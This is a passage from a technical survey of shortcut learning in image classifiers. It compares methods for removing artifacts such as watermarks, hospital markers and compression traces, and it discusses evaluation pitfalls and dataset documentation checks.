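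Bareeva and colleagues tested R-ClArC on images of artificial birds and on ISIC 2019, where the artifacts were patches, skin markings and reflections. They report that it reduced the damage caused by correction while keeping reliance on the artifacts low. To use it, developers must know the artifact and have examples with and without it. They also need either a list of affected classes or a reliable detector, since the network still uses any artifact that the detector misses.

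### Dropping features and subtracting relevance

When developers reuse a pretrained network, they can discard the features that respond to an artifact before training their own final layer. Bykov and colleagues tried this with DenseNet-161, which passes 2,208 features to its final layer. They ranked the features by how well each distinguished images with Chinese watermarks from clean ones. They then removed the most sensitive features and trained a new final layer on Caltech-256, a dataset of images of everyday objects.

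Leaving out 0.5% of the features, about 11, significantly reduced the new classes' sensitivity to the marks. Leaving out up to 10%, about 220, reduced it further without a significant loss of accuracy. The method needs no labels for existing images, but developers must know what the artifact is and be able to add it to clean pictures. The score also measures each feature separately, so a final layer could still combine many features that respond only weakly to the artifact.

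Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, leave the network unchanged and correct its output. They divide the activations at one layer into a few groups of directions, or subspaces, and use LRP to calculate how much each contributes to a class score. The relevance of subspace $k$ is

$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c)$$

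where $a$ is the list of activations, $U_k$ projects them onto the subspace, and $c$ gives the relevance per unit of each activation. An optimisation procedure chooses the subspaces so that each is highly relevant for some pictures and none dominates overall. Because the relevances add up to the score, the researchers can subtract an unwanted one. They subtract only the amount by which $R_k$ exceeds its average over training pictures of the class, since the subspace may also contain legitimate evidence.

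Example maps showed that one of four subspaces extracted for the class "carton" in VGG16 responded strongly to the watermark's Chinese characters. The relevance of this subspace distinguished training images where the model relied on the watermark from other training images with an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best SpRAy cluster.

One test of the correction used validation pictures of cartons and of the four classes that VGG16 most often confuses with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. Adding a watermark to 25% of the pictures that did not show cartons lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. The correction regained 3.6 points, and retraining the last layer on watermarked pictures regained 4.8. If the test used all 50 validation pictures per class, these gains amount to 9 and 12 pictures out of 250, a difference of only three pictures.

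Chormai and colleagues' method needs no artifact labels or artificial examples, but a person has to recognise the artifact in the maps. In this case, the researchers already knew about the watermark. The correction also changes only the score for "carton", so any other class that responds to Chinese characters would need a separate correction.

### Penalising the wrong explanation

Another approach is to add a penalty during training whenever an explanation gives importance to the artifact. Ross and colleagues proposed an early version in 2017. In a general form, the training objective becomes

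$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_i M_i\, E_i(x)^2$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, $E_i(x)$ is the importance of pixel $i$, and $M_i$ is 1 where the pixel should not matter and 0 elsewhere. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new penalty. Developers must therefore mark the artifact in each affected training image, or have software that can find it.

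In the two-feature example, the gradient of the score is the list of weights. The lettering feature has a weight of 3, so the penalty on it is $\lambda \times 3^2 = 9\lambda$, and training lowers this penalty by reducing the weight. Unlike a projection, training can also increase the weight of the horse feature.

Rieger and colleagues calculated the importance of a group of pixels with contextual decomposition, which separates that group's contribution to a score from the rest. They applied the penalty to the coloured patches in ISIC. Learning from images with patches had lowered the AUC on images without patches by only about 0.01, so that AUC is not a sensitive measure of the penalty's success.

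Anders and colleagues warn that penalties on a network's attribution maps do not guarantee a correction, because the maps can change while the predictions stay the same. For example, if the penalty covers the padded border of an aeroplane picture, the network could get the same values from the edge pixels instead.

RR-ClArC, a later member of the ClArC family, applies the penalty inside the network to discourage the output from changing along the artifact direction. It therefore needs examples to estimate that direction instead of a mask for every image.

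### Retraining on generated counterexamples

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, start from a suspicion that something is wrong. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), works in rounds:

1. A generative model alters a training picture just enough for the classifier to change its answer.
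2. A teacher, who may be a person or another program, compares the two pictures and decides whether the alteration changed what the class is really about.
3. If it did not, the altered picture joins the training set with its original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the larger set.

One test trains a classifier to recognise smiles in portraits with a copyright tag in the bottom right corner. The opacity of the tag correlates with smiling. To change the original classifier's answer, the generative model altered the tag. The teacher judged that the expression had not changed, so the altered portrait kept its label. After the correction, the generative model had to alter the face to change the classifier's answer.

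The researchers compared CFKD with several other methods, using 1,000 pictures per dataset and a correlation of 0.96 between artifact and class. If this is an ordinary correlation coefficient and the classes are balanced, only about 20 of the 1,000 pictures are exceptions to the pattern. The researchers measured average group accuracy, which gives equal weight to four groups, the two classes with and without the artifact. A classifier that used only the artifact would get every picture right in two groups and every picture wrong in the other two, so it would score 50%.

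The table shows the portraits and Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides in which the hospital correlates with cancer.

| Method | What it does | Portraits with tag (%) | Tissue slides (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| DiffAug | Adds random alterations by a generative model | 63.1 | 55.3 |
| GroupDRO | Trains for the group with the worst results | 56.3 | 72.6 |
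| DFR | Retrains the last layer with more weight on rare groups | 53.0 | 71.9 |
| P-ClArC | Projects out the artifact direction | 65.9 | 72.1 |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to the artifact direction | 68.7 | 81.3 |
| CFKD | Adds generated counterexamples | 79.6 | 78.7 |

CFKD also came first on the other three datasets, where the misleading feature was a background, a person's sex or the size of a cell structure. The researchers gave GroupDRO, DFR and both ClArC methods perfect labels for the artifact. CFKD had no labels, but its teacher in these tests was a network trained on a larger dataset without the artificial correlation. Developers who had such data could train a classifier on it directly.

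A human teacher also improved the classifier in a test with grey squares, though less than the network did. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to guessing, so the gain depended on the teacher's knowledge, not just the additional pictures.

The result also depends on the generative model. On the tissue slides, three alternatives to the one the researchers chose gave no improvement or made the classifier worse. On the tagged portraits, one alternative did almost as well (79.4%), but the other two reached only about 61%.

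CFKD can work even when the artifact and the class always occur together, where DFR has no rare images to give more weight to. Bender and colleagues report that CFKD remained effective in this situation on both the grey squares and the tagged portraits. The ISIC patches are such a case, because no malignant image has one. A generative model could in principle supply the missing images of melanomas with patches, but a dermatologist would have to judge whether each generated lesion still looked malignant.

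## How well the removal methods work when tested

A corrected classifier can have good overall accuracy and still fail on the few images where the artifact suggests the wrong class. Average group accuracy reduces this problem by weighting each combination of class and artifact equally, but high accuracy on most groups can still mask low accuracy on one. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst. If a classifier is right on 100%, 100%, 90% and 10% of the images in four groups, its average group accuracy is 75% and its worst-group accuracy is 10%. For a skin classifier, the group with 10% accuracy might be melanomas with a coloured patch beside them.

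### Five methods on small, skewed datasets

Delzer and Bender used both measures to compare DFR, GroupDRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD on five kinds of images. Two were the portraits with a copyright tag and the tissue slides from two hospitals. The other three were computer-generated squares, where the misleading feature was the brightness of the background; portraits labelled by hair colour, where it was the person's sex; and microscope images of ovarian follicles, where it was the size of the follicle.

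Every dataset except the follicles has two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class and 2% of the other have the misleading feature. In the asymmetric version, those shares are 50% and 2%. The asymmetric version resembles the ISIC skin images, where patches appear only beside benign lesions.

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each of the nine datasets and applied every method to that network. GroupDRO needs group labels for every training and validation image, DFR needs a balanced set with group labels, and the ClArC methods need examples with and without the feature. CFKD needs only a teacher and no group labels.

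The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent when the other four methods had perfect labels. The last column is the plain average over all nine datasets.

| Method | Tagged portraits, symmetric | Tagged portraits, asymmetric | Tissue slides, symmetric | Tissue slides, asymmetric | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 1.0 | 9.2 | 42.1 | 22.3 |
| DFR | 34.1 | 1.5 | 23.0 | 60.5 | 35.8 |
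| GroupDRO | 4.8 | 42.7 | 53.9 | 75.6 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | 27.6 | 14.3 | 62.6 | 65.3 | 47.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 32.6 | 65.4 | 68.7 | 54.9 | 60.5 |
| CFKD | 51.2 | 84.4 | 45.9 | 36.2 | 63.4 |

Every method helps on average, but none is reliable. GroupDRO raised average group accuracy on the symmetric portraits by 5 points, but accuracy on the worst group fell slightly. On the symmetric tissue slides, CFKD had the second-highest average group accuracy, yet it was right on fewer than half of the images in its worst group, which is worse than random guessing on a two-class task.

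CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but this is not independent confirmation that it works. Bender helped to develop the method, and Delzer and Bender both co-wrote the 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues that compared it with the same competing methods. The two papers report identical average group accuracies on the symmetric portraits and tissue slides for every method except DFR, so these results probably come from the same runs. Delzer and Bender also cite independent benchmarks of other correction methods in which ordinary training sometimes matched or outperformed them.

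### Why the methods failed

DFR retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group. The rarest groups had eight training images each, so the balanced set usually contained 32 images. The network had generally memorised these already, so retraining had almost no errors to correct. DFR worked much better on the follicles, where the balanced set had 93 images per group and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly.

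DFR's developers recommend retraining on images that the network has not seen. Delzer and Bender did not do this because holding images back would have changed the starting network for every method. Their results therefore probably understate how well DFR works with more data. GroupDRO had similar difficulties because the researchers applied it to an already trained network instead of using it from the start.

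The two ClArC methods require choosing settings, such as the layer where the correction applies. For P-ClArC, the researchers tried 13 positions, two classes from which to estimate the artifact direction, and two ways of estimating it, at least 52 combinations in all. They kept the combination that did best on the validation images, which included only two from each rare group.

A corrected network that is right on half of a rare group has a 25% chance of classifying both of the group's validation images correctly. If 20 such networks made independent errors, the chance that at least one would get both right is $1 - 0.75^{20}$, or 99.7%. Variants of one network make similar errors, so the real chance is lower, but a large search can easily select a network that was only lucky. For the asymmetric hair-colour portraits, a projection after the first layer did best on the validation images, but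 a projection after the sixth did best on the test images.

RR-ClArC was even harder to tune. Small changes in its settings could drastically alter the result, and good settings for one dataset did not carry over to another. GroupDRO and DFR had few settings to choose, which probably made GroupDRO's results steadier.

CFKD failed on the asymmetric tissue slides. Average group accuracy stayed at 75.4%, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not find the cause. The generated slides looked plausible to them, but they note that judging such images takes expertise in pathology. CFKD also needed the most computation of the methods tested.

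### When the labels come from clustering

Developers rarely have perfect group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with labels from SpRAy. They could not get usable labels for four of the nine datasets. On the symmetric tagged portraits, SpRAy assigned 30 images to a rare group with only 10 true members, and six of the 30 were correct. RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy on these portraits fell from 32.6% with perfect labels to 12.6%. On the follicles, its average group accuracy was 68.8%, lower than the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

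Automatic clustering almost never produced usable clusters, so the researchers had to draw them by hand in ViRelAy. They doubt that someone who did not already know the misleading feature could have reached the same result.

SpRAy also found an unplanned artifact. Some tissue slides from one hospital have a black bar across part of the image, and in the symmetric dataset these slides all happened to belong to one class. The clusters followed the bar instead of the hospital's colouring. This ruined the labels for the experiment, but an auditor would have wanted to know about the bar.

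### Fixing one shortcut can strengthen another

Each dataset in that comparison had one designated misleading feature, but real datasets tend to have several. Li and colleagues therefore tested how correcting for one affects a classifier's reliance on the others. On ImageNet, they measured reliance on watermarks (using ImageNet-W), texture and background. Texture and background are not artifacts, but a network can rely on them instead when it can no longer use an artifact.

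Li and colleagues also built UrbanCars, a dataset in which a network must recognise the type of car while both the background and another object in the picture correlate with the answer. Each of the two classes has 4,000 training images, so a preference for one class cannot come from unequal class sizes. It could in Waterbirds, an older benchmark in which one class makes up 76.8% of the images.

Methods designed to combat shortcuts often reduced a classifier's reliance on one shortcut but increased its reliance on another. Li and colleagues call this a Whac-A-Mole dilemma.

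Removing one shortcut can make a classifier rely more on another. Suppose a logo and a grey border always appear together in the training images of one class, and a classifier gives each a weight of 2, so together they add 4 to the class's score. Developers then paste the logo onto images of every class, so it no longer predicts anything. Training can recover the old score by raising the border's weight to 4. A new image with only the border then has 4 wrongly added to its score, instead of 2.

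The size of the effect depends on how much the two cues overlap. If the logo and the border occurred independently within each class, the best weight for the border in a simple linear classifier would not change when the logo stopped being useful. A deep network might still come to rely more on the border, because it may have learned little about the border while the logo was enough to predict the class.

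Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which trains several final layers on top of one shared network. Each layer is trained on images altered to disrupt a different shortcut, and the method combines the layers' outputs according to which alteration an image seems to have. They report that it reduces reliance on several shortcuts without increasing reliance on others. Developers need a suitable alteration for each shortcut, so the method offers no obvious protection against shortcuts they haven't identified.

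*Peel, Don't Whack* points out that any set of image edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data. It also cites a proof that training data alone cannot always identify a shortcut, because two causal explanations can fit the same data but imply that different features will remain reliable elsewhere. In those cases, people need outside knowledge, such as how a hospital stores its images or why some sellers stamp their photographs.

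### Removing planted marks from the training images

Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, correct the dataset instead of the network, so that a later network trained on the same images cannot relearn the shortcut. Their method, DictXAI, describes each image as a sum of small patterns from a dictionary:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j d_j + d_0$$

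Here $d_j$ is a pattern, such as a short stroke, and $\alpha_j$ is its strength in the image. Most strengths are zero, and $d_0$ is the part of the image that the patterns do not capture. LRP can then assign relevance to patterns instead of pixels, and subtracting $\alpha_j d_j$ removes one pattern and leaves the others.

In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers planted a mark in every training image of the digit 6: a horizontal stripe, a dotted line in varying positions, or a small signature in the bottom right corner. They ranked the patterns by how much their relevance overlapped with the mark, removed the top-ranked ones from all the training images and trained a new network. In the test images, the mark appeared equally often on all ten digits, so a network that still used it would make many mistakes.

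| Planted mark | Patterns removed for best accuracy (%) | Pixels removed with ordinary LRP for best accuracy (%) | DictXAI's gap to a network trained on unmarked images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal stripe | 2.8 | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| Dotted line | 5.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Signature | 1.0 | 5.7 | 0.2 |

The four other methods tested divide an image into square patches, frequencies or wavelets (small wave patterns). None of them outperformed the original network on the stripe or the dotted line. Some left grey patches or distorted the whole digit, and relevance maps suggest that the retrained networks responded to this damage.

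The results are nearly perfect, but the conditions were favourable. The artifacts were planted, and Schnake and colleagues used a mask that showed exactly where each one was. They also chose the number of patterns to remove that gave the highest accuracy on the test images with the evenly spread marks. A developer with only the original collection would have no such images and would have to guess how many patterns to remove.

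Images of digits are also unusually easy to clean because they are small, greyscale and mostly empty. Schnake and colleagues warn that the number of patterns needed can grow exponentially with the size of the input. The method has not yet been shown to remove a half-transparent watermark from a photograph of a carton, where the watermark's lettering overlaps the printing on the box.

### Directions that carry real evidence

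The ClArC methods can remove useful information along with the artifact. Suppose that developers estimate the artifact direction as the difference between the average activations with and without the artifact. The artifact shifts the activations by $\delta$, and membership of the second class shifts them by $c$. In a symmetric dataset, 98% of the images with the artifact belong to the second class, compared with 2% of those without it. The estimated direction is then

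$$v = \delta + (0.98 - 0.02)\,c = \delta + 0.96\,c$$

Projecting out this direction would remove much of the evidence for the class. If the direction is computed from images of a single class, the two $c$ terms cancel. But in the datasets of Delzer and Bender, one side of the comparison then has only eight training images. If those eight also share a pose or a tissue type, that shared feature becomes part of the direction.

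Some features are also hard to separate even with plenty of images. For example, a person's sex and hair colour both affect how the hair in a portrait looks. On the symmetric hair-colour portraits, projecting after the first layer lowered average group accuracy. P-ClArC gained less than two points on either version of that dataset, even with perfect labels.

### Repairs that fit one version of an artifact

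A correction based on one version of an artifact may miss other versions. If a second version shifts the activations in a different direction, a projection removes only the part of that shift that lies along the first direction. With a cosine similarity of 0.5 between the two directions, $\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2}$, or 87%, of the second shift's length remains. A penalty on sensitivity to the first direction would similarly fail to penalize sensitivity to the remaining part.

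Most of the evidence for this failure is indirect. For example, ResNet-50 responds unevenly to different scripts, and scale bars unevenly affected the skin classifier that Winkler and colleagues tested.

Most tests of corrections cannot show whether a correction works on other versions of an artifact, because they use the same version for the repair and the evaluation. The DictXAI test, for example, used digits with the same kind of mark in training and testing. A more demanding experiment would correct a network with one set of watermarks and test it on watermarks with different lettering, positions and opacities.

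### What a fair test needs

The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that researchers rarely compare correction methods under the same conditions. It also criticizes the usual evaluation for confirming only that a model avoids a known shortcut, not that it uses meaningful features instead. A fairer test would use real artifacts and an external test set not used in the correction, and would also measure accuracy on clean images.

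Tests on real artifacts matter because planted ones are usually too uniform. The copyright notices on horse photographs vary, and scanner traces run through the whole image, which makes both harder to deal with than a planted stripe. The tissue slides are more realistic because their colour differences come from real hospitals, but the researchers selected the images to make the link between hospital and cancer extremely strong.

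The external set must not be used for any decision, including which layer to choose and when to stop removing patterns. It also needs enough images in the rare groups. Estimating an accuracy near 50% to within about 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 385 images per group. The smallest group in the hair-colour test had 165, which gives a margin of error of nearly 8 points. The follicle test used only about 150 images across all four groups.

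Clean accuracy matters because a network can ignore an artifact by becoming worse at everything. On the symmetric squares, a network trained with GroupDRO learned to classify about half of the rare images correctly but made more mistakes on the common ones. Reporting each group's accuracy separately would reveal this trade-off, as would testing for other known shortcuts before and after the repair.

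The tissue slides could have provided much of such a test. Delzer and Bender report that the original collection covers four hospitals, and they used images from two. They could have corrected the network on those images and tested it once on images from the other two hospitals.

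## What the cases share and where they differ

The seven cases differ in where the artifact entered the data, whether a person could see it, and how researchers found, tested and tried to repair it.

| Case | Where the artifact entered | Visible to a person? | How researchers found it | Test that confirmed it | Repairs tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag on horses | Source website | Yes | Relevance maps | Cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a car | Several methods, on tags planted in portraits |
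| Padded borders on aeroplanes | The researchers' own code | Yes, but they look like sky | Clustered relevance maps | Making pictures square in six ways | None reported |
| Chinese watermarks on cartons | Source website | Yes | Clustered relevance maps | Pasting watermarks onto validation pictures | Copying the mark onto other classes, dropping features, subtracting relevance |
| Hospital markers and scanner signatures | Clinical workflow and capture device | Markers yes, signatures mostly not | Naming the hospital from the image, external tests | Swapping markers, varying disease rates | Cropping to the lungs, keeping each hospital's slides in one group |
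| Ink, rulers and patches on skin | Clinical workflow | Yes | Looking at the images, heat maps | Photographing the same lesions with and without ink | Cropping, penalising explanations, projecting out the artifact direction |
| JPEG traces in detectors of generated images | File format | Rarely | Comparing the files of real and generated images | Compressing real photographs | Matching formats and sizes, making generated images from real ones |
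| Logos, compression and camera traces in encoders | Source website, file format and capture device | Logos yes, traces no | Attributing similarity, recovering the settings from embeddings | Pasting logos, photographing objects with two cameras | Deleting feature maps, altering training pictures more heavily, adding a layer |

### Visibility, discovery and repair

People added most of the visible artifacts on purpose, whereas devices and software left the invisible traces as a side effect. The aeroplane borders are an exception because they were visible but software produced them.

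How researchers found each artifact depended largely on how visible it was. They found the copyright tag, the aeroplane borders and the carton watermarks, which occupy a definite part of the picture, through attribution maps. To find compression, scanner and camera traces, they mostly compared files or trained a classifier to predict where an image came from. Researchers did not discover the artifact from the score on the original test set in any of the seven cases.

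Developers can crop out a mark that stays in one place, but to deal with a trace in every pixel they usually have to change how they collect the images or train the model. For example, *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022) used software to find the lungs and cropped each X-ray around them. This gave the study's best results in detecting COVID-19, an AUC of 88% or 82% depending on the direction of the X-ray beam. Cropping removes text near the border but not any traces the scanner left in the lung area of the image.

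The table contains only artifacts that someone found and published. Visible marks are easier to find and describe, so the table probably overrepresents them.

### When the source marks the class

In most of the cases, one class came largely from one source. Suppose that a mark $M$ occurs only on pictures from source $S$, and equally often on all the classes in that source. Then for any class $y$,

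$$P(y \mid M) = P(y \mid S)$$

If 90% of the pictures from a website show horses, a picture with the site's copyright tag has a 90% chance of showing a horse. The same is true of a picture with any other feature unique to the site, such as an unusual compression setting. Erasing the tag leaves these other features in place. Similarly, a network could still recognise NIH X-rays from regions far from the metal token.

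A shared source doesn't explain the aeroplane borders, because their link with the class came from the sky in the photographs.

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, were the first to directly measure how well a program can recognise which dataset an image came from. They trained a linear support vector machine on 1,000 random training images from each of twelve datasets, including PASCAL VOC and ImageNet, and tested it on 300 images from each, repeating the test 20 times. They tried four ways of describing an image, from tiny thumbnails to summaries of edge directions. The best gave 39% accuracy, compared with 8% for guessing, and accuracy was still rising at the largest training size.

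Differences in subject explain part of this, since some datasets contain more city scenes and others more countryside. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the experiment with cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, and accuracy was 61%, against 20% for guessing. But the cars also differed between datasets. Caltech-101 mostly showed them from the side, and ImageNet had a disproportionate number of racing cars. The experiment therefore measures everything distinctive about a dataset, including its subjects and viewpoints as well as its artifacts. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) similarly uses "capture bias" for the effects of both the device and the photographer's preferences.

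Modern networks are much better at this task. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports 84.7% accuracy in distinguishing three large web collections, where guessing would give 33%. Accuracy on new pictures improved with more training samples, so the network was not just memorising. In *Name that manufacturer* (2020), a classifier identified which of four studies a brain scan came from with 66% accuracy, against 25% for guessing. According to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), researchers now use the test in fields as varied as licence-plate and emotion recognition.

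A recognisable source creates a shortcut only when it is linked to the label, so developers need to know which source each image came from.

### What dataset records leave out

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document, like the datasheet of an electronic component, describing its motivation, composition, collection process and recommended uses. A datasheet for PASCAL VOC could have listed Flickr as the source of the photographs, but this would not have exposed the copyright tag without records linking individual pictures to their websites.

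Many dataset download pages don't describe, even in general terms, how the data were collected or processed. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four repositories. They found that 95% described tasks the data had already been used for, 53% described how the data were collected, and 39% described sampling, cleaning or labelling. None listed an erratum, the obvious place to warn users about artifacts discovered later. The study was not limited to image datasets, and the datasets' accompanying papers may contain more detail.

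*Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) examined 458 competition tasks from 2018 to 2023. Of these, 43% lacked information about the scanner or other capture device, and 25% had no description of their metadata. Only 19% sufficiently explained how the organisers had divided the data into training and test sets. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether images from one hospital appear in both.

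*VIDS* (2026) scored four well-known medical datasets on their provenance records, and the average was 0.4 out of 5. The sample is small, and the study proposes its own documentation standard, so its checklist rewards the kind of record it recommends. It also acknowledges that no standard had required this information.

Ramos and colleagues note that the camera settings for everyday photographs can usually be recovered from Exif tags, which the camera writes into the image file, but that most datasets do not include these tags. They could not establish why some encoders keep more traces than others, partly because developers often train on private data and do not disclose the details.

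Records can also omit visible artifacts. *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography* (2024) examined EMBED, a public collection of 398,458 breast X-rays with no record of skin markers, small objects that show up on the image. The researchers labelled 22,012 images by hand and found circular markers in 22% of them. The share in the whole collection may be lower, because they chose some of the images with a model that detects artifacts. EMBED had a tag for images taken with special compression, but many of those images lacked it.

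*Dataset Collections* (2026) proposes a more detailed record for medical datasets. The record would list which earlier datasets a new one reuses, any known overlap between them, and the main preprocessing steps. The overlap entry would help developers choose an external test set, since two collections with different names may share images.

### An order of checks

The cases suggest five checks. Those that need only the data come first, because they take little effort and can prevent a bad training run. Attribution maps require a trained model, and removal and insertion tests require a suspected shortcut. The external test comes last so that it stays independent of the earlier decisions.

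Developers can begin by tabulating metadata by class, including file format, image size, website, hospital and device. Such a table would have shown that GenImage's photographs were JPEGs and its generated images were PNGs, and that pneumonia rates differed between hospitals. It would have revealed the horse tag or the carton watermark only if it listed each image's source website. It would have missed the aeroplane borders, which were not in the distributed files.

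Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, turn this check into two measurements. Utility is how strongly an attribute is linked to the label, and detectability is how well a network can infer the attribute from the image. An attribute is risky when both are high. In ISIC 2019, the year of collection and the height and width of the image had the highest utility (0.048 to 0.052, compared with 0.035 for age and 0.003 for sex). Their detectability was 0.86 to 0.89, even though the researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same size. These attributes may be proxies for the camera or clinic. The audit covers only recorded attributes, and the ISIC metadata it used had no entry for ink or coloured patches.

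The next check is to hide the subject and train a classifier on what remains. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, blacked out the centre of X-rays from four collections and trained a network to predict which collection each image came from. The AUC for distinguishing any two collections was at least 0.92, even after they adjusted the contrast and trimmed the images to similar proportions.

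Some of the information outside the subject may come from ordinary facts about the patient, so a metadata-only classifier is a useful comparison. *Mask of Truth* trained one to predict pneumonia from patients' birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and it reached an AUC of 0.60. Networks trained on X-rays with a rectangle over the lungs reached at least 0.74, so the rest of the image contained predictive information beyond those three facts.

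Masking the object would have revealed the hospital markers and, as Bissoto and colleagues found, the cues around skin lesions. On PASCAL VOC, a classifier could succeed with the horse masked by using either the tag or the hurdles, so a follow-up test would be needed to tell which. The same applies to aeroplanes, where both the real sky and the padding would remain. Masking would have missed the carton watermark, because it lies across the box and would be hidden too. Masking also works poorly for detectors of generated images, because the evidence they need is spread across the whole picture.

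Clustering attribution maps can help find marks that the metadata don't record. Lapuschkin and colleagues used this method to find tags in horse images and padding in aeroplane images, and it was later used to find watermarks in carton images. It would probably have missed compression and scanner traces.

Removal and insertion tests would not have found any of the seven artifacts on their own, but they can show that a suspected artifact matters little, such as the garbage-truck watermark in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. The tests are easy to run for a logo or a JPEG setting but much harder for a scanner signature, because a clean version would require a second image of the same patient from another machine, which for X-rays means more radiation.

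An external test set would have revealed the COVID-19 shortcuts. Maguolo and Nanni also trained networks to detect COVID-19 from the masked X-rays, using negatives from two collections, and tested them on negatives from another. The AUC was between 0.36 and 0.68, so the cues around the lungs mostly failed on the new negatives. The lowest values came from a collection of children's X-rays, probably because they looked so different from the training negatives that the network classified them as COVID-19.

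External tests can also give false reassurance. Torralba and Efros trained classifiers on each of six datasets and tested them on the other five. For cars, average precision fell from 53.4% within a dataset to 27.5% elsewhere, but classifiers trained on the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%. Because the study tested only cars and people, it could not expose the tag on the horse images in the same collection. An external test would probably have missed the borders on the aeroplane images too.

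Many medical developers have no second source of data to test on. The median task that Reinke and colleagues examined used data from one centre.
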